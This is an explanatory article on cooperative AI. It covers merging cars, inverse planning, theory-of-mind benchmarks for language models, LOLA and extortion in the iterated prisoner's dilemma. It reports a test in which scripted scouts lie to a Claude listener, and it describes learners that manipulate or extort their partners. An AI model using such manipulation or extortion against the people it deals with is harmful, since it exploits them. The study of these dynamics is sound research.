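# Cooperative AI: machines that treat other agents as agents, and ethics as coordination

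## What does it mean to treat another agent as an agent?

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can work with people and other machines that have their own goals. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue its goals, based on what it believes, such as a driver, a company, a robot or a program that trades shares. Much of the research concerns how a machine predicts the behaviour of the agents around it. In making these predictions, the machine can treat another agent as an obstacle, whose behaviour stays the same whatever the machine does, or as an agent, which notices what the machine does and responds.

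Suppose a self-driving car has to merge from a slip road onto a busy main road. It needs a gap of 6 seconds, but the traffic leaves gaps of only 4. If its planning software treats every other car as an object moving at a fixed speed, it predicts a collision or a near miss on every path onto the main road, so the car waits forever. If the software instead predicts that some drivers will slow down when the car signals, it can find a way to merge. In traffic moving at 10 metres per second, the gap has to grow from 40 metres to 60, and a driver who slows to 8 metres per second for ten seconds opens the extra 20 metres. This plan can work even if most drivers refuse. If one driver in five is willing, the car has to try about five drivers on average.

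The two versions of the car can have the same sensors and brakes, but they use different probabilities to predict traffic. Let *x* be the car's planned path and *y* the paths of the other cars. Software that treats the other cars as obstacles computes p(*y*) once, then searches for an *x* that is safe given that prediction. If it treats them as agents, it computes p(*y* | *x*), a new prediction for each plan it considers. When the other cars do not respond to the car's path, the two probabilities are equal and the simpler calculation works just as well.

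### The freezing robot problem

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot moving through a dense enough crowd stops or swerves needlessly because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The obvious cause seemed to be uncertainty. Predictions of where each person will be get less precise the further ahead they go, and soon the places people might be cover the whole floor. Engineers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely.

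*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that more precise predictions of people's movements cannot solve the problem of navigating crowds. Even a planner that knows exactly what path each person would take if they ignored the robot will fail in some crowds. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, the planner finds no opening and sends it the long way round, even when they would willingly let it through. People can move through crowds because everyone adjusts their path slightly for everyone else, which Trautman calls joint collision avoidance.

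He built a statistical model in which each predicted path, including the robot's, adjusts to the others, and tested it over 488 runs at peak hours in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. With nearly one person per square metre, the version that also modelled where diners were heading did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way. The successful model represented diners' destinations and a regularity in how people make room, but nothing about what diners believed. To avoid freezing, a robot needs to predict how people will adjust to its movements, which requires much less than theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent wants, believes and intends.

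Self-driving cars still have this problem. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) attribute it to planners that take the predicted paths of human drivers as fixed inputs. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running five planners, all built on the same prediction model, in a driving simulator. When merging into an adjacent lane, the planner with fixed predictions succeeded 37.5% of the time, while a planner that probed the other drivers' reactions succeeded 75% of the time.

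The second scenario, merging from an on-ramp, is stronger evidence that modelling a response is not enough. Three planners that let the predicted traffic react to the car, but did not probe, collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for the planner with fixed predictions. They predicted that the approaching driver would give way, and sometimes the driver did not. The probing planner had no collisions, but each scenario had only 20 runs, and a planner that crashes one time in ten would still get through 20 runs without a collision about one time in eight. The explanation for the other planners' crashes is still plausible, because a driver who is able to give way may choose not to.

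Probing means acting partly to learn. The car edges forward and the software registers whether the other driver slows, which helps it tell a yielding driver from a stubborn one. Wang and colleagues measure how much the car has learned as clarity, defined as 1/(1 + *P*), where *P* is the variance of the software's estimate of the other driver's character, such as aggressiveness. Low clarity widens the safety margin and raises the value of probing. Both effects fade as clarity approaches 1, and the car proceeds to merge. Over 500 simulated lane merges, Wang and colleagues report success in 94.6% and collisions in 1.2%, compared with 85.6% and 3.2% for a planner that allowed for risk but did not model the driver's character. Both papers used simulated drivers, so the figures show the benefit of probing with drivers of that design, and real drivers may be harder to read.

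### Five ways to represent another agent

Designers can represent the driver on the main road in the car's software in at least five ways, not only as an obstacle or an agent.

| Represented as | What the software assumes | What the merging car does |
|---|---|---|
| Static obstacle | It stays where it is | Steers round it |
| Moving object | It keeps its course whatever the car does | Waits for a gap |
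| Tool | A given input produces a known output | Signals, and counts on the gap |
| Opponent | Its gain is the car's loss | Expects the driver to close the gap |
| Peer | It has goals of its own, which partly agree with the car's | Signals, checks the reaction, merges if the driver yields |

The planners that crashed on the on-ramp treated the other driver roughly as a tool that would open a gap when nudged. Mustafa and colleagues describe the underlying structure as leader and follower, in which the planner's car acts and everyone else adapts.

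Modelling other drivers in detail is worth the extra computation when it would change what the machine does. Planners that model every driver as a rational decision-maker need computation that grows rapidly with the number of cars, and human drivers are not reliably rational. A car can pass a parked van without modelling anyone's intentions, but merging into dense traffic depends on what other drivers will do. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) deals with cars that move at about 5 metres per second, with gaps that can be under 2 metres. The merging car can't count on a large enough gap appearing, so it has to find a driver who is willing to make one.

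### Predicting, caring and respecting

"Treating someone as an agent" can mean predicting them well, caring about their goals, or respecting their claims. People often confuse these meanings. In *Implicitly Cooperative Agents through Impact-Aware Learning*, Rother aims to treat others as "explicit agents" instead of "dynamic obstacles", and his design separates prediction from concern for the other agent's goals. One part infers what the other agent is trying to do. Another estimates how the machine's actions would affect that agent's success and gives that effect some weight in the machine's choice.

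A machine can predict how another agent will respond without giving any weight to that agent's interests. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compares a selfish car with a courteous one. The selfish car merges just in front of a human driver, who has to brake. To do this safely, it needs a good model of how the driver will respond. The courteous car can use the same model, but it also gives some weight to the driver's inconvenience, so it leaves enough room for the driver to keep the same speed.

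Respecting another agent's claims differs from both predicting its behavior and weighing its interests. Suppose that cutting in would save the car's passenger 10 seconds and delay the other driver by 3, and that the other driver has right of way. Software that only predicts will cut in if it expects the driver to brake. Software that gives both people's time equal weight will also cut in, because 10 is more than 3. Software that respects the right of way will signal and wait for the driver to let it in, regardless of the net time saved. The merging experiments measured completed merges and collisions, so they provide evidence about prediction, but no evidence that a machine that predicts people better will care about them more. Any argument from this research to ethics has to explain how better prediction would lead to more care.

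### Games, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each party has a payoff for every possible outcome, a number that represents how much it wants that outcome. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own policy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An equilibrium is not necessarily good, because parties can remain in one even when a Pareto improvement is obvious. Here, "partner" means the other agent in an interaction, friendly or not, though many papers use "opponent" instead.

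In a coordination problem, the parties want the same outcome and have to match their actions to get it. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Even when the parties want the same thing, a lack of trust can make coordination hard. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives each hunter 1 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting hare, and −1.2 for hunting the stag alone. If a hunter thinks the partner will join the stag hunt with probability *q*, the expected payoff from hunting stag is *q* − 1.2(1 − *q*), which is above zero only if *q* is more than about 55%. If both hunters think the probability is lower than that, they both hunt hare and get 0, when they could each have got 1 by hunting the stag together.

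In a bargaining problem, the parties all prefer some agreement to none, but each prefers a different agreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. One gets 2 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky, the other gets 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, and both get 0 if they split up. Going to either concert together is an equilibrium, and switching from one to the other makes one friend worse off. Two cars that reach a narrow bridge at the same moment have the same problem.

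In a social dilemma each party gains by acting selfishly, and all lose if all do so. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs, yours first, are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. Defecting is better for you in both cases, which game theorists call strict dominance, so you do not need to predict what your partner will do. Your partner faces the same payoffs, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The figures vary between papers, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses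 4 instead of 5, but the order of the payoffs creates the dilemma.

Machines can face these problems even when they care about almost the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower choice. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. Once both are at 6, each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. Each further drop also benefits the agent that makes it, until both choose 0 and get 2 each. With a finer scale of qualities, the collapse still happens even if the bonus is an arbitrarily small part of the payoff.

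### Coordination, cooperation and the four capacities

Researchers do not use "coordination" and "cooperation" consistently. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) collects conflicting definitions from research on multi-agent systems. Some researchers call agents cooperative when they share information or learned policies, and others when they have the same payoffs. One taxonomy defines cooperation as coordination between agents who are not antagonists. Robots that harvest a field along fixed routes look like a cooperating team, though they may never adapt to one another. Nandi and Eliott worry that observers will also assume well-coordinated machines are morally sound.

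From here on, coordination means matching actions when every party wants them to match. Cooperation is broader. Following a definition that Dafoe and colleagues give in passing, it means acting so that all parties benefit when a worse outcome for them was possible, including when someone is tempted to act otherwise. Neither word implies approval. Companies that fix prices cooperate with each other, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. The definition of a cooperative disposition is less settled, and the Cooperative AI Foundation calls formally defining it an ongoing area of research.

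"Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which Dafoe and colleagues wrote in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave the field its name and much of its agenda. They complained that machine learning had become famous through games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, which are rare. Games for two players with two actions each fall into 144 distinct types if classified only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the field from AI alignment, which concerns a "vertical" relation between a person and the machine meant to serve that person. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and studies the "horizontal" relation between several parties whose interests all matter.

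They sorted the skills that cooperation needs into four capacities and illustrated them with examples from driving. Understanding is knowing what others want, believe and can do, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes a police officer's wave, or an urgent warning about debris to the cars behind. Commitment is the ability to make promises others can rely on. A driver may make room for a car that has to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving across rather than stay in front. Institutions are the rules and norms that govern driving, from priority at junctions to congestion charges.

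Understanding is the capacity most relevant to the merging car's problem, but in the prisoner's dilemma it isn't enough to produce cooperation. Both players already know every payoff, and each still gains by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues point to commitment instead. When one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best reply is to cooperate.

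## How does a machine work out what another agent wants, knows and will do?

When a self-driving car merges, its software has to predict whether other drivers will yield. Drivers who will yield look the same as those who won't until they act, so the software has to infer each driver's goal from their movements.

### Reasoning backwards from actions to goals

The standard method, inverse planning, comes from research on how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) that people expect others to act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals, and use that expectation to infer the goals from the actions. The method's usual name comes from their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

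An inverse planner reverses ordinary planning by working out an agent's goal from its actions. It starts with a list of goals the other agent might have. For each goal, it calculates how likely an agent with that goal would be to take each possible action, then compares those probabilities with what the agent did. The agent only has to be roughly rational. If the observer assumed perfect rationality, a single mistake would permanently rule out the true goal. Many models therefore use a rule such as P(*a* | *g*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*a*, *g*)), where *Q* is how well action *a* serves goal *g* and β is how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent acts at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action for its goal when β is large.

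Suppose the driver on the main road either wants to let the merging car in or wants to keep their place, and the software starts by giving each goal a probability of one half. The driver eases off the accelerator. A driver who wants to let the car in would do this with probability 0.8, and a driver who wants to keep their place would do it with probability 0.3, perhaps because of traffic ahead. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then divides by the total:

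P(lets the car in | eases off) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the driver eases off again, the same step raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. If the driver had held their speed the first time, the probability would have dropped to 0.22. The software can also use its estimate of the goal to predict what the driver will do. Before the first observation, it put the probability that the driver would ease off at 0.55. After seeing the driver ease off once, it puts the probability of this happening again at 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.66.

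The software accounts for what the driver knows in the same way. A driver who holds their speed may want to keep their place, or may not have seen the car's signal. The software can assign a probability to each combination of goal and belief, but it will often need to observe several actions to tell the combinations apart.

The software can only infer goals that are on its list. If the driver is slowing down for an exit and exits aren't on the list, the software still assigns a probability of 0.88 to the driver wanting to let the car in. The second observation may also provide less evidence than the first, since a driver who slows for a lorry will probably keep slowing for it.

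### Working out whether a partner means to cooperate

The list can include goals that concern another agent. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used inverse planning to model how people judge whether one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in its way. The observer in that case watches from outside, but an agent that takes part in the interaction has to make the same judgement and then decide what to do about it.

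Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues studied this in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), using small video games on a grid. Each of two players steers a circle towards a square of their own colour. A player loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the square. The round ends as soon as either player arrives, so both can earn the 10 points only if they arrive on the same turn. They can't occupy the same square or swap places. No move is cooperative in itself, since a step to the left may help or block the other player depending on where the two players are.

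The model plans in either a cooperative or a competitive mode. In the cooperative mode, it works out what a single planner controlling both players would do to maximise a weighted sum of their scores, *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, and carries out its own half of that plan. In the competitive mode, it maximises its own score and assumes that the other player is heading for their own square and ignoring everyone else. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate which mode the partner was in. If both players score in a social dilemma, cooperation is the only good explanation, whereas in a coordination game they may just have been lucky.

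The model also estimates the weight *w* from earlier rounds. In one game, one player has to take the long way round and gets 7 points, while the player who waits gets 9. A player who takes the long way once is more likely to take it again, so an unequal split can become a habit without anyone proposing it.

About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. The model's predictions of how often each pair would cooperate correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with how often they did. Versions with only one of the two modes did worse, especially in the social dilemmas, where their correlations were 0.45 and 0.30 in one and about zero in the other. This comparison is more informative than the full model's high correlation, because that model predicted each round after seeing all of the pair's earlier rounds, and pairs tend to repeat themselves. Inference was also easier in these games than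 on a road, because coloured squares showed everyone what the other player wanted.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, asked whether an agent that makes such inferences would survive in competition with simpler ones. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values outcomes by the rule

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

where *R*ᵢ is its own payoff, *R*ⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to *j* having the same rule. It treats a player it is sure of as it treats itself, and gives no weight to a player it is sure is different.

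Suppose Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3. If Bob is a Reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3*B* to him, so he gives whenever *B* is above one third. The simulations start *B* at 0.5, so he gives at first. If Alice then declines a chance to give, Bob's *B* falls below 0.05 and he stops giving. If she declines after Bob has refused to give to her, he learns much less, because a Reciprocator in her position might have done the same. To tell these cases apart, Bob has to estimate what Alice believes about him, and she has to estimate what he believes about her. The simulations limit this regress by having players work from what both of them have seen.

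The Reciprocator played in a program called the Game Generator, which draws new options and payoffs for every meeting, so a fixed rule such as "repeat the partner's last move" cannot apply. The other players were Selfish, valuing only their own payoff, or Altruistic, valuing everyone's equally. Types that earned more were copied more often. When pairs met only once or twice, Selfish players took over. From three meetings on, the Reciprocator became the most common type, and with nine meetings it stayed ahead of Selfish players until almost 30% of actions were mistakes. The Reciprocator could also learn by watching others, so cooperation survived even when no pair met twice. This cooperation was fragile when players misperceived what they saw, and Selfish players won at an error rate of 7.5%.

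In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where classic fixed strategies can compete, the Reciprocator beat them in nearly all the tested combinations of game length, error rate and payoff. The fixed cooperative strategies broke down once more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Reciprocator withstood error rates two to three times as high.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present this as evidence that theory of mind enables cooperation. Their simulations support the narrower claim that good inference can keep concern for others from being competed away. They can't show that inference creates the concern, because it is part of the Reciprocator's utility rule from the start, and inference only determines who receives it. Altruistic players, who care about others without that filter, do badly when Selfish players are around. The researchers call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because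 it cares only about players it takes to be like itself.

### Predicting a partner without knowing its goals

Somebody has to write the list of goals or types that these models choose from. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. Their system, LILI, compresses each encounter with a partner into eight numbers, called a latent strategy, and uses them to predict how the partner will behave in the next encounter. During training, it learns to choose numbers that let it reconstruct what happened next and what reward it received. The numbers needn't correspond to anything a person would call a goal or a belief.

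The main test was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. A standard reinforcement learner, which learns from reward by trial and error, treated the striker as fixed. It learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44%. LILI stopped 91%. Because blocks on the left earned a bonus, LILI also learned to steer the striker to the left. The striker aimed there 41% of the time, compared with about a third when LILI did not plan for its influence.

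Against a human expert, a version of LILI that predicted its opponent's play but did not try to influence it blocked 29 of 40 shots, and the standard learner blocked 18. The full version was too brittle to play people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when a human's aim was slightly off.

LILI shows that a machine can predict a partner well, and even manipulate it, without representing what the partner wants. But what it learns may not carry over to a new situation. If the table had a second goal, eight numbers fitted to the old game would give little idea where the striker would aim. An observer who knew that the striker wanted to score could work it out. Baker and colleagues had already made this kind of prediction from goals for agents whose surroundings change. Researchers have kept looking for simpler substitutes for beliefs and goals. For example,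 *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) treats people as following short scripts.

### Can language models use what they know about others?

Large language models learn from text about people who want, believe and misunderstand things, and they can answer many questions about what a person in a story believes. When an agent works with others, those answers matter only if they change what it does. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to test both answering questions about another agent's beliefs, which it calls "literal" theory of mind, and taking those beliefs into account when acting, which it calls "functional" theory of mind.

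The benchmark has 300 tasks set in simulated 3D homes. In most of them, two or three language-model agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) have to move objects or open and close things. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, holds some private facts and can send only a few messages. One agent might put a bowl on a table that another agent can't see, so the other won't know about the bowl unless someone tells it. The harder tasks involve up to three levels of knowledge, as when A has to know that B knows that C knows where the bowl is. The researchers first ran each task with every private fact revealed to everyone, and discarded it if the agents still failed. Failures on the remaining tasks are therefore unlikely to come from trouble handling objects.

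A task counts as solved when the agents meet its physical goals. At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what another agent knew. They ran every task three times, and the table shows the average success rate per run as a percentage.

| Model | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
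| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

*Some runs were missing and counted as failures.

On the hard tasks, no model solved any task in all three runs, but the average score on belief questions was 45.0%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what, such as passing on a fact too late.

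The standard tasks don't fit that conclusion so well. Both Gemini models did better on those tasks than on the belief questions about them, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both. The way the hard tasks were made probably explains some of the difference. Of the examples given to the program that wrote them, 90% were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set, which steered it towards failures to act. The belief questions also seem to have been easier in the hard set, because even the four models with complete runs scored higher on them there. The results are good evidence that answering and acting are separate skills, but weaker evidence that models generally know more than they use. They date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

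The partners in these tasks tell the truth, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which one partner sometimes lies. A Claude model, the listener, makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts. Each reports part of the truth, but one also lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

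The listener can catch the liar because the reports overlap. If one scout reports that a road is clear and another reports that it is blocked, either could be lying. If a third scout agrees with the second, and there is only one liar, the first scout must be the liar. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that averages all the reports, and with another that drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score.

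A Bayesian listener that assigns zero probability to a scout lying can never learn that one is, however many contradictions it sees. Anthropic instead concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but aren't disposed to act on this understanding unprompted. The scout test can't show which explanation is right, because it scored only the decisions. A model that missed the contradictions would get the same score as one that noticed them and kept averaging. The scouts also followed a script, and a liar that adapted to the listener would be harder to catch.

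### Is inference enough?

A machine that understood its partner perfectly would still have to decide what to do with that knowledge. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects will lead to outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. Their agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Each agent maximised (1 − λ) times its own expected payoff plus λ times its partner's, so λ = 0 is pure self-interest and λ = 1 is pure altruism. An optional inference module estimated from the partner's moves how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and caring the partner was, and added a small reward for learning more.

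In games of 100 rounds between identical agents, those with λ = 0 never cooperated with each other, with or without inference. With inference and λ = 0.6, agents cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds. In another test, the researchers fixed the partner's λ at 0.7 and varied the agent's own. Inference helped most when the agent's λ was 0.4, raising mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%. At λ = 0.2, inference raised it from 1.8% to 2.2%.

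The most striking of these results can be derived from the payoffs without a simulation. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, and considers only the current round, cooperating beats defecting by 5λ − *p* − 1. At λ = 0 this is negative for every *p*, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. At λ = 0.6 it is positive for every *p*, so the agent cooperates with anyone. The agent's belief about its partner can change its decision only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

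Near that range, inference can matter more than the test with a fixed partner suggests. Inference raised mutual cooperation from 28.5% to 53.0% when both agents had λ = 0.4, and from 1.5% to 19.5% when both had λ = 0.3. The exact thresholds are unreliable, because a second set of runs, also with the partner at 0.7 and inference off, gave 49% mutual cooperation at λ = 0.2, where the first had given 1.8%.

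An agent with unconditional concern for others can be exploited. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, scoring 0 per round while its partner scored 5. The Bayesian Reciprocator would have stopped cooperating, because its concern depends on what it infers about its partner. As a next step, Albarracin and colleagues suggest making λ respond to the partner. They set λ themselves in this simulation, so the results don't show whether an agent would come to care about others through training or experience.

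All of these comparisons used agents that considered one round at a time. When the researchers let an agent with λ = 0.3 plan two rounds ahead against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, its cooperation rose from 47.0% to 94.7%. Even a purely selfish agent could have a reason to cooperate. If it expects tit-for-tat to cooperate this round, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating now and defecting next time earns 3 + 5 = 8. An agent that repeats this calculation every round keeps putting off the defection. So the finding that inference can't replace concern holds for agents that ignore the future, but an agent that looks ahead and correctly predicts that its partner will respond in kind can cooperate without caring about the partner.

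## Why do self-interested learners defect, and what changes when they model each other's learning?

A selfish agent that looks ahead can have good reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat. But many machines get their policies from reinforcement learning, and two selfish machines trained this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting in every round, even though each could have rewarded the other for cooperating.

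### Why naive learners drift into defection

A naive learner tries to increase its own reward while treating the other agents as part of a fixed environment. After each batch of games, it changes its policy in the direction that would have earned it more against the partner it just played. But the partner has been learning from the same games, so its policy will be different in the next batch, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. A naive learner ignores how its partner will respond over the whole of training, much as the merging car that froze ignored how drivers would respond over the next few seconds.

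*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, including one in which both players always defect and one in which both play tit-for-tat, so the rules don't force mutual defection. A simplified version shows why naive learners tend to find the worse equilibrium of these two. Suppose each player's policy has two numbers: the probability *a* of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and the probability *b* of cooperating after the other defected. Early in training both numbers are near one half, so neither player responds to what the other does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating against such a partner earns 1.5 per round on average, and always defecting earns 3.

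Cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner responds strongly to what the learner does. Against a partner with the numbers *a* and *b*, always cooperating earns 3*a* per round and always defecting earns 1 + 4*b*. Cooperating is better for only one in six of all possible pairs of *a* and *b*. So both learners usually start to defect more, which makes each a worse partner to cooperate with. Once both defect almost always, an occasional cooperative move earns nothing.

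Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The pairs averaged −1.98 per round.

### LOLA: learning with the partner's next step in view

The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed is known as LOLA, after the paper's title. Let θ₁ be the numbers that set your policy (its parameters), θ₂ those that set your partner's, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the total reward you can expect when the two policies meet. A naive learner changes θ₁ by a small step in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write ∇₁V₁:

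θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the size of the step. A LOLA learner instead evaluates its return after the partner's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so that Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). If this step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The partner's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how you play. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant for simplicity, gives the LOLA update:

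θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term multiplies two effects. ∇₂V₁ is how much you gain or lose when the partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much a change in your policy would redirect the partner's learning. Their product moves your policy towards one that leads the partner to learn to act in ways that benefit you.

In the simplified game, suppose *a* and *b* are both one half, and the partner cooperates half the time whatever you do. Raising either number lowers your immediate return at a rate of 0.75, so a naive learner lowers both. But your return rises at a rate of 3.5 as the partner cooperates more. Raising *a* strengthens the partner's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 3, and raising *b* weakens it at a rate of 4. LOLA's added term is therefore 3.5 × 3 × η = 10.5η for *a* and −14η for *b*. If η is more than about 0.07, the LOLA learner raises *a* and lowers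 *b*, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

In the full game, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, their rate of tit-for-tat play fell to 66.4%.

One of LOLA's flaws is that it assumes its partner is naive, so when two LOLA learners meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other's learning without adapting to being shaped. The paper describes a later method that tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, which mixes LOLA with a more stable update that has stronger guarantees of converging.

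LOLA also needs the partner's parameters. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a grid, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, but those that had to estimate the parameters from behaviour did so about 60% of the time.

The main obstacle for large models is the amount of computation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size quadruples the computation, which rules the method out for language models with billions of parameters.

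### Extortion

When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a naive one, both did better than two naive learners paired together, but the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Five years earlier, Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, had worked out how large such an advantage can be.

They proved that a player can use a fixed policy to guarantee itself a larger share of the gains, however the partner plays. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 1 from mutual defection, and anything above 1 counts as a gain. An extorter with a factor of 3 makes its average gain three times its partner's. The following policy does this using only the previous round's outcome.

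| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extorter cooperated, partner defected | 1/2 |
| Extorter defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always defects, the game soon settles into mutual defection and both get 1. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The partner then gets 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extorter gets about 3.73. No other policy earns the partner more, so a partner that cares only about its own score should cooperate in every round. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of policies as the extorter's, with a factor of 1.

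A naive learner is easy to extort because it changes its strategy only to raise its own score. Press and Dyson simulated learners that took small steps towards a higher score against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten examples they plotted, the learner reached its maximum score of 1.59, while the extorter got 3.94. A player with a theory of mind can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope that the extorter will notice and accept less. But if the extorter has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing achieves nothing.

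Two fixed extorters do badly together because each is set to gain more than the other, which is only possible if neither gains anything. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that for this reason extortion does not last in large populations where players copy successful strategies, though it can help break up a population of defectors and let cooperative strategies in. When two separate populations adapted to each other, the one that changed more slowly could extort the other, and in one simulation it took more than 90% of the gains on average.

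### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

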